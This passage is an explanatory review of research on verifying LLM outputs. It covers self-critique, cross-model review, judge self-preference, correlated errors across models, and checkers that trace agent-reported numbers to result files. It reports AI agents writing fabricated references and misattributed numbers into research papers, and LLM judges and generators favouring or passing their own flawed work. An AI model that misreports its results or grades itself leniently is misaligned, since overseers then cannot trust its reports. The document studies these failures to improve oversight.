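In their last experiment, they trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate errors in four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. It beat the large version, which had only a prompt and three examples, on four of the five tasks. Its accuracy of 6% to 38% was still too low for the repairs to be worthwhile, but the result suggested that training could improve error-finding without a larger model.

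### Self-critique compared with a program

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's judgments of its own answers with those of a program that is never wrong, using 100 instances of each of four puzzles. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised.

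In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again with access to the full history, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, the program judged the answers and told GPT-4 either just that an answer was wrong or what its first error was. In the last condition, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the same question afresh, up to 25 times, until the program accepted an answer.

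| Puzzle | Single answer | Self-critique | Program, right or wrong only | Program, first error | Fresh attempts (up to 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

On three of the puzzles, most of the gain came from having many attempts and a program to recognise a correct one. The program's feedback on GPT-4's errors made little difference. The exception was Blocksworld, where pointing out the first error brought accuracy to 87%, compared with 68% for the same number of fresh attempts, and GPT-4's own critique also helped.

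The failures came largely from rejecting correct answers. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones, so a correct colouring was slightly less likely to pass than a wrong one. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

However, these accuracy figures may understate how useful GPT-4's verdicts are as a filter. In the Game of 24, it accepted 79% of correct expressions and 10% of wrong ones. If those rates held for its own first answers, releasing only the ones it accepted would raise reliability from 5% to about 29%. In Blocksworld, the same calculation gives an increase from 40% to about 75%, with 45% of answers released. The loop lost this advantage because it made GPT-4 replace every answer it rejected. Still, a program that checks the arithmetic in the Game of 24 would raise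 reliability to 100%, and it needs very little computation.

### Training a model to revise its answers

The experiments of 2023 and early 2024 tested models that had not been trained specifically to review their own work. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, set out to teach this skill. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got 52.6% of 500 competition mathematics problems right at the first attempt and 41.4% after reviewing its answers. The review changed 4.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

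Training the model to imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones didn't help much. Reviewing its own answers then improved the model's score by 1.8 points at best, and one version of this training stopped it from correcting anything.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model could take a shortcut by improving its first answer and then repeating it. To prevent this, the first stage of training rewards only the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse.

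After training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% after review. It now changed only 1.4% of its answers from correct to wrong. It improved less at fixing wrong answers, correcting 14.5% of them, up from about 10%, so it had mainly learned when to leave an answer unchanged.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts gave a first-answer accuracy of 61.8%. Learning to self-correct added another 2.6 points but required a second attempt. Self-correction still helped when Kumar and colleagues equalised computation. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent attempts added 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions for revisions added 10.5. On a set of programming problems, a trained version of Gemini 1.0 Pro gained 12.2 points from review, compared with 3.0 before training.

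The trained model revises its work without an answer key, so this is self-review. But throughout training, both attempts were graded against an answer key or a set of program tests. Few research claims come with such a key, and the study doesn't show whether a way of revising learned on mathematics problems would carry over to them.

### One model as solver and verifier

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got large gains from prompts alone, on problems that demand a full proof. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six such problems. Their pipeline works like this:

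1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for complete rigour and tells the model to present partial results if it can't find a full proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always exhausts its allowance of reasoning in the first step, so this step also gives it more computation.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as an examiner. It gets the problem and the solution, and goes through the solution step by step without trying to repair it. Its report classifies each issue as a critical error or a gap in the justification.
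4. Optionally, the model reviews this report and deletes complaints that don't hold up.
5. The model revises the solution in response to the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the examination five times, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, had already given the same models 32 tries at each problem and let each model pick its best solution for human grading. The chosen solutions scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. Both methods relied on the model's own judgment, but MathArena used it only to choose among finished solutions.

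The comparison isn't exact, because Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to obtain a correct solution and did not match the computation MathArena used. Better evidence comes from a contest for university students held after they published their code. MathArena ran the pipeline itself with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it at 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

Neither result measures reliability. Huang and Yang observe that the verifier seldom misses critical errors, but they do not count how often it does. Requiring five passes is also less strict than it looks, because the same model gives all five verdicts. No model solved the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie.

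The verifier is only partly separate from the solver, because both have the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). The solver does not decide whether its proof is accepted, since a fixed rule requires five passes. But the verifier has almost no information of its own. Huang and Yang turned off web search, code and all other tools, so it has only the problem, the written proof and what the model already knew, which makes the pipeline a form of self-review. Huang and Yang suggest having different models check each other's work as a next step.

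Proofs are a favourable case for self-review, because everything needed to find the error is on the page.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked their generator to write a proof and assess it in one response. The generator tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separately trained verifier could easily find flaws.

They had trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. They rewarded it for matching these scores, but it could give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. So mathematicians also rated the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained another model on these ratings to check that the reported faults existed and justified the score.

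The generator then learned from the verifier. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy of the generator's assessment of that proof. If a proof was flawed, the generator received a higher reward for assessing it as flawed than for assessing it as correct.

As the proofs became harder to mark, the system began marking them itself. It produced many reports on each new proof and then checked whether the reported faults were real. A proof got a low score if enough reports with confirmed faults agreed on that score, and a full score if no reported fault was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the mathematicians entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with expert judgment.

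The finished model both writes proofs and grades them. On the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs, reviews each one 64 times and rewrites the best. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 reviews, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded the results found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

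How the model handled the problems it failed to solve is more informative about reliability. Fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews, and on the others the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. A verifier that behaves like this has a low false pass rate, even though it has the same weights as the generator. However, the three contests that mathematicians graded in this way have only 24 problems in total, and "typically" doesn't specify how often the model found the faults. Some of the paper's other comparisons are weaker evidence because they use the system's own verifier as the judge.

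Huang and Yang's examiner had only general training and a prompt. The DeepSeek model's training also included mathematicians' verdicts on proofs and on reviews of proofs, so its self-review draws on outside judgment. Contest problems resemble its training problems, and its judgment may be worse on research questions that do not.

### Self-review by newer models

Models without special training in self-correction have also changed since 2023. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five newer ones with the same basic procedure and no answer key. The table shows their accuracy before and after review on three kinds of problem: SAT, open-ended reasoning tasks from the benchmark BBEH, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

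| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

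(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first two columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last.)

Every figure in the table rises, which is a real change from the 2023 results, but the reasons differ. On SAT, the models kept nearly all their correct assignments and fixed between half and all of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the four weaker models abandoned more than half of their correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its correct answers, yet its accuracy still rose because it had so many wrong answers to change that some became right. This looks more like guessing again than recognising an error, and it would be useless for deciding which claims to release.

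In Codenames, a word-association game, the same model revised its first idea in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. When a review nearly always leads to a change, the change is almost no evidence of whether the original was good.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was much better than the other models at keeping its correct answers. On open-ended BBEH tasks, it changed about 0.5% of them to wrong ones, while the other models changed between 7% and 25%. It improved only slightly, partly because it had little room to improve. On those tasks it fixed only 9% of its wrong answers, a lower share than any other model, which might mean that a strong model's remaining errors are harder for it to detect. But on the multiple-choice part of BBEH it fixed 25%, close to the highest share, so the results don't settle whether this is true.

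The study compares one answer with an answer plus a review, but it doesn't test what a second independent attempt would have achieved with the same computation. The debate experiment of 2023 showed that adding this test can reverse the conclusion.

### What a prompt can change

Improving the first prompt takes less effort than any review. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much a prompt's wording matters. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 100 times under each of four prompts. One prescribed a format for the answer, one left the format open, one began with "Please answer" and one with "I order you to answer".

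Politeness had large effects on individual questions. Switching between the polite and the commanding prompt changed GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on two questions, in opposite directions. Across all questions these effects largely cancelled out, and five of the six overall comparisons between the two prompts showed no significant difference. Someone who tests a prompt on a handful of questions could therefore easily find a trick that doesn't work in general.

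The format instruction had a more consistent effect. Without it, the share of questions that a model answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly more than half the time hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have made the models' answers steadier without helping them solve more questions. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o answered about 47% of the questions correctly more than half the time, but only about 30% correctly every time.

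Asking a model to think step by step is probably the best-known prompting technique. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025) that it modestly improved the average performance of models that don't reason at length by default, but also made their answers more variable. On reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through a problem before answering, the gains were marginal and the answers took 20% to 80% longer. This would be expected if training has already taught these models to reason step by step.

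Telling a model to act as an expert helps even less. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, researchers in the same group tested such instructions on six models, using graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Accuracy didn't improve consistently and sometimes fell.

Prompts that give the model information it lacked have worked better than prompts that only ask for care. Stating the full requirement of the writing task raised the score by almost 29 points over the weaker first prompt. In Huang and Yang's first experiments, hints to use induction on one problem and coordinate geometry on another reduced computation, although the pipeline later solved both without them. Their detailed instructions on what counts as an error may also have helped, but Huang and Yang did not test the prompts separately from the loop. Asking a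 model to review its answer carefully, or to answer as an expert would, adds no information about the problem.

An instruction such as "verify every citation" can be of either kind, depending on the harness. If the model can search a library catalogue, the instruction may lead it to look up each reference, which is external verification, though the model can still skip this step. Without a search tool, the model can only consult its memory again. None of the experiments above tested this instruction on a research task. The closest is the HotpotQA experiment, in which GPT-4 answered a sample of 100 questions from memory and its accuracy fell from 49% to 43% after two rounds of review. A model without a search tool can still write that it has verified every citation, so a reader needs the search log to know whether it looked anything up.

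## Experiments that compare kinds of verifier

In most of the experiments so far, the verifier was the same model that had done the work. A developer who wants a more independent verifier can use another company's model or a program that contains no model. How much either option helps depends on how often the new verifier misses the generator's errors.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

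Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and one run by HuggingFace (349 models). For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. This measure leaves out questions that both got right, so two models don't look alike merely because they are accurate.

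Every HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The tested pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On the HuggingFace questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

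More accurate models agreed more often. On HELM, the paper's regression predicts about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a company adds only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same rise in accuracy adds 5 points, while sharing both a company and a base architecture adds 14. Switching companies therefore removes some of the correlation, but most remains.

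Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that also uses the probability each model gives to each option. It compares the agreement they observed with what they would expect from two independent models:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For example, suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions. If they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65% of questions. If they agree on 80% instead, κ is about 0.42. A κ of zero would mean that they agree no more often than independent models would.

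Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. κ tended to rise with accuracy. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

This could weaken cross-model review as models improve, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong on 60% of the questions the generator gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on half of those, it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. A better judge might be wrong on only 35% of those questions but give the same wrong answer on 70% of the ones it misses, so it would accept about 25%. The better judge catches more errors even though its own errors match the generator's more often. The risk is greater when the generator improves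 too, because the better judge may also make the errors that remain.

Mistakes in the answer key may also explain part of the trend, because two excellent models will give the same correct answer to those questions and both be marked wrong. The evidence on similarity also comes mainly from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues caution that good measures for free text don't yet exist.

Both groups also tested models as judges. Kim and colleagues used a judge's own answers as the answer key and found that the judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked the errors they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

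Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). If the small model's written answers were no more accurate than its multiple-choice ones, the judge accepted at least half of the wrong written answers.

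*Beyond Self-Checking* reports correlations of 0.77 between models of the same family and 0.54 between models of different families. If these figures applied to two verifiers that each miss 20% of errors, both would miss about 16% of errors if they came from the same family and 13% if they came from different families, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Using different families would close less than a third of the gap between same-family and independent verifiers. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 frontier models, describes a similar limit on systems that vote or choose among models, which depends on how often the models fail together.

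### Models judging their own text

A model may also be a poor judge of its own work because it favours its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between two summaries, one of them their own. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, and reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

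If two models judged summaries only on quality, their average preferences for their own summaries over each other's would add up to one. The sum was greater than one for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose in step with their ability to recognise them. In another test, the researchers labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes falsely. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to prefer whichever summary was labelled as theirs. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

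A model that prefers its own text may have written the better text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference score for the response's quality from the score the model gives itself, and counts only the difference as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests another explanation, that a judge that can't answer a question may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is better, regardless of who wrote them. With a control for this, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, although the remaining examples accounted for about 90% of the total self-preference.

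Self-preference therefore seems real, but less widespread than the early results suggested. It affects how reviewers compare texts, whereas most research claims need to be checked for truth. Hiding the author's name from a reviewer is easy and may reduce the bias, but it won't help the reviewer notice an error it would have made itself.

### A second model as reviewer

Song's experiment with reviewers from different companies tests more directly whether changing the model helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10 pieces of Python code, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact or a missing function. Song compared ten kinds of review and ran each kind three times on every document, for 900 reviews in total. The table shows six of the ten kinds. Except for those in the original conversation, these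 reviewers saw only the finished work. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only if both are high.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in that conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
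| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its F1 was not significantly higher than that of the same model in a fresh session. Only the second review differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. The fresh session also did little better than the original conversation. Song had previously reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but this shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points after Song excluded one run whose records might not be genuine model output.

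Two reviews of different kinds found more errors than two of the same kind, but much of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than a different one. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh-session reviews by the same model found 64, a statistically significant difference. On the documents with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference.

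The counts also suggest that the two reviewers tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation of about 0.31. Separately, they found 56 and 64 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Song describes the data as "consistent with" a reviewer's capability mattering more than its independence, but not as proof of it. Other researchers have cited the paper less cautiously, for the finding that capability matters as much as independence. The main evidence for capability is that GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.3 points of F1 when both could see the original request, although both were different models from the generator. Only one model represented each level of capability, so the experiment cannot separate capability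 from other differences between the models.

The best reviewer also depended on the material. On code, the model that wrote it scored highest when it reviewed in a fresh session. On tutorials, every version of cross-model review beat every version of same-model review. Song attributed about 9% of the cross-model reviewers' false flags to the reviewer's own training, and most of these claimed that a feature or tool did not exist.

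The scores are open to considerable doubt. Software matched each reported problem to the planted errors by location and keywords, so a reviewer could get credit for pointing to the right line for the wrong reason. Reporting a real error that nobody had planted counted as a false positive. The documents and error descriptions were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the run used for the main comparison were in English. The software may have missed matches in those reviews as a result, which would have made GPT-5.4 look better than it was.

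### Where unsupported numbers come from

A number in a paper can be checked differently, because the run that produced it usually leaves a file. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tackled fifteen open research problems. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, comparing each with the agent's result files.

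Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The files supported 158 of the other 211, while 47 were misattributed and 6 had no source in the files. Misattributed numbers made up 89% of the unsupported ones, or about 81% after the researchers adjusted for how they had drawn the sample. The six without a source were not necessarily fabricated, because an agent may have quoted a published value or computed one without saving it.

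One paper presented a standard deviation from another experiment as the proposed method's error. Another credited the proposed method with the baseline's score. A third reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds in a log.

Results from the benchmark's own judge, a language model, showed a similar pattern. Criteria on whether the paper matched the code failed in 52% of cases, while criteria on hard-coded results failed in 1%. In one case the paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the data), but the logs recorded 320.

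The labels are good, but both annotators co-wrote the study. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims that both labelled, after one of them had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. The findings also come from computational and physical science, and other fields may have a different mix of errors.

Searching an agent's files for each number caught few of the unsupported ones. The search accepted 87% of them in one sample and 95% in another. Its precision was barely higher than if it had accepted every number, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere.

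### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deterministic checker that tests whether a number comes from the result that the paper describes:

1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, along with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files, together with the file names, headings and labels attached to them. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that the agent merely typed is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
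3. It looks for entries that round to the reported value. A reported 0.8749 matches 0.87487, and 8.04% matches 0.0804. It sets aside bulk data, such as long lists of raw values.
4. It scores how well each matching entry's labels fit the text around the claim.
5. It changes the last digits of the number to make ten decoys, and scores them in the same way. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
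6. It certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score in step 4 is

(words in common) / (√(all distinct words in either) × √(words around the claim))

If a claim has 9 relevant words around it and an entry has 4 attached to it, with 3 in common, the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. Dividing by the number of distinct words prevents an entry with a long, generic description from matching everything.

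In one paper, a sentence gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another sentence gave a result of 0.1000. This value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

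The context score and the decoys catch different errors. Adding the context score to a plain search that ignores bulk data raised precision from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys didn't improve precision on the labelled numbers, and it reduced recall. But when the researchers gave the checker altered numbers that were certain to be wrong, the decoys cut the share it certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys would matter most for an agent that invented results, which rarely happened in this sample.

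### Precision and coverage

The complete checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of those 85 traceable, a precision of 92%. The researchers fixed the checker's thresholds before labelling anything, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. In the held-out sample, from papers not used in development, the checker certified 29 numbers, of which 27 were traceable.

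Adjusted for sampling, the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers and about a third of the traceable ones. In the held-out sample, 19 of the 31 numbers it left uncertified were traceable. Some appeared in sentences with several numbers, where the extra words diluted the score. For others, a generically labelled entry outranked the correct one. The checker is therefore useful for deciding what to release automatically, but not for deciding what to reject.

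In the held-out sample, looser thresholds raised recall from 34% to between 51% and 55% but lowered precision by about seven points. They also made the checker three to seven times as likely to certify a decoy.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the claim in context and the three best-matching entries, the same evidence that the annotators had seen. The table compares the methods on the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

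| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable (of 94) | Unsupported (of 35) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 33 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 11 | 89% |
| Deterministic checker | 57 | 51 | 6 | 89% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 | 98% |

Across all the labelled numbers, Claude accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all 19 of them misattributed, and the checker accepted 7. But Claude also accepted about 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the checker, so the two methods had similar precision. If these were the only options, a reader who wanted most of a paper checked might reasonably prefer Claude. Someone publishing numbers without further review would care more about Claude's higher false pass rate, especially if the numbers came from an agent that misattributes many of them.

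The last row shows that the checker has a bigger advantage because it errs on different numbers. Of the 35 unsupported numbers, the two methods accepted one in common, compared with about two expected if their false acceptances were independent. The theory of correlated errors predicts this for a check of a different kind, although 35 numbers are too few to measure the correlation well. The methods are also not fully separate, since Claude relied on the checker to find the candidate entries. Song's two model reviewers, by contrast, missed more of the same errors than independence would predict.

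Requiring the checker and Claude to agree leaves 43 traceable numbers unapproved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. Of the numbers that Claude called traceable but the checker left uncertified, 80% were traceable.

All of this depends on access to the agent's files. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

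A program is also not automatically independent of the generator, because the generator may decide what the program tests, even though the tests themselves run deterministically. In Alwani and Wang's *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, one model wrote both a solution and the tests for checking it. Errors in the solution carried over into the tests, which gave a false acceptance rate of 13.8%. The rate rose from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest.

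### Different judges, different pass rates

Many questions about a paper are too broad for a program like this one, so benchmarks often use a model as the judge. GPT-6 Astra was the official judge for the papers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study. The researchers regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions, criteria and grading code. Astra had passed 6 of the 30 on research integrity, while Claude passed 12.

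Each judge gave the same verdict on 93% to 100% of criteria when it graded a paper again, but the two judges agreed with each other on only 82%. Repeated grading by one judge would not have shown how much the pass rate depended on the choice of judge. Claude failed only about five percentage points fewer criteria per paper than the other judge, but the gap in pass rates was larger because a paper had to meet every integrity criterion to pass.

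Claude was most lenient towards agents built on models from its own developer, Anthropic, but the difference between developers was not statistically significant. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best results, so self-preference by OpenAI's judge probably doesn't explain those agents' lead. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody checked the judges' disagreements by hand, so the study doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

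The official judge and the deterministic checker differed too. Across 99 papers, the checker certified 76% of the numbers from the agent built on Astra and 63% from another OpenAI agent, but only 8% to 17% from the other seven. The judge gave one of those seven, built on Claude Opus 5.5, an integrity score almost as high as the second OpenAI agent's, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that it may have checked a few headline numbers, which were right, and not the many others. They did not label enough of that agent's numbers to test this hypothesis.

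How well a model judge works can depend on how developers set it up, as well as on which model they choose. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge for agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as booking a flight. The judge writes its criteria before it sees what the agent did, because otherwise it tended to write criteria that suited the agent's behaviour. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so that it doesn't overlook evidence from early in a long task or have to search through every image at once.

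This judge had a false pass rate of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. The three systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's design. However, the researchers tracked agreement with human verdicts as they revised their judge, and attribute about half of the improvement in agreement to better criteria alone.

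## Experiments that keep the model and change the workflow

Testing a verifier shows which errors it can catch, but not how much it improves finished research when built into the workflow. Researchers can measure that improvement by running the same model in different workflows and comparing the results.

### Two workflows for 200 studies

Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out 200 social-science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. Half of the studies used a constrained workflow called HLER, in which fixed R code prepared the data and estimated the results, while the model handled only the reasoning, such as proposing questions and interpreting estimates. A person had to approve each study at three gates: the research question, the identification strategy (the argument that a comparison reveals cause and effect) and publication. The person made the first two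 decisions before the final estimates were visible, so a striking result could not sway them.

In the other half, the model wrote its own data and estimation code, and the software moved on from each stage without anyone's approval. Both workflows split the reasoning among the same agents, with identical prompts.

Three experts judged every study, by majority vote. The data could answer the question in 37% of the unconstrained studies and 83% of the constrained ones. Credible identification rose from 31% to 65%. Consistency, meaning that the text matched the estimates and the references were real, rose from 29% to 78%. Critical failures fell from 72% of runs to 16%. The table sorts the failed runs by their most serious defect.

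| Defect | Unconstrained (of 100) | Constrained (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Question the data cannot answer | 17 | 4 |
| Data-processing or execution error | 1 | 1 |
| Identification failure | 15 | 5 |
| Fabricated reference or fact | 21 | 3 |
| Text that contradicts the results | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 16 |

Zhu and colleagues take the rarity of data-processing failures as confirmation that fixed code is reliable, but the unconstrained workflow also had only one such failure, and it had no fixed code for these steps. Faulty data processing may have caused other defects, which the table records instead.

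### Counting the withheld studies

Withheld studies count as successes in the 16% failure rate, and the unconstrained workflow had no way to withhold a study. The experts found that 35 constrained studies lacked credible identification, but only 16 counted as failures for any reason. An approved study with that defect would have counted as a failure, so the gates must have withheld at least 19 of the 35.

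That leaves at most 81 released studies, of which 16, or at least 20%, were flawed. The unconstrained workflow released all 100, and 72 were flawed. Reliability therefore rose from 28% to at most 80%, while yield fell from 100% to at most 81%. Withholding 19 studies would not explain this large improvement, because even if all 19 had been flawed, the unconstrained workflow would still have released 53 flawed studies.

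The identification results are a fairer comparison because they include the withheld studies. By this measure, failures fell by about half, from 69% to 35%, rather than fourfold as in the headline figure. The constrained workflow probably also produced more sound studies. The unconstrained workflow produced 28, and the constrained one produced between 26 and 65. The low end applies only if no study had more than one kind of defect, but in the unconstrained workflow the defects nearly always occurred together.

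The experts did not know which workflow had produced a study, but a record that ended with a refusal to publish could only have come from HLER. The gates added both a person's knowledge of the field and a veto, so the experiment doesn't show what the same person could have achieved by giving advice that the model was free to ignore. Zhu and colleagues also did not record how long people spent at the gates or whether different people would have made different decisions.

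### Gates and fixed code

Another 80 runs on two of the datasets tested the two features separately. The table shows failure rates, with 20 runs per cell.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

On average, fixed code lowered the failure rate by 30 percentage points and human gates lowered it by 20, but only the effect of fixed code is statistically significant at the 5% level. Fixed code prevents some errors by taking a task away from the model, but it isn't a verifier because it doesn't assess any claim. The stronger result in this experiment therefore supports limiting what the model does rather than checking its work afterwards.

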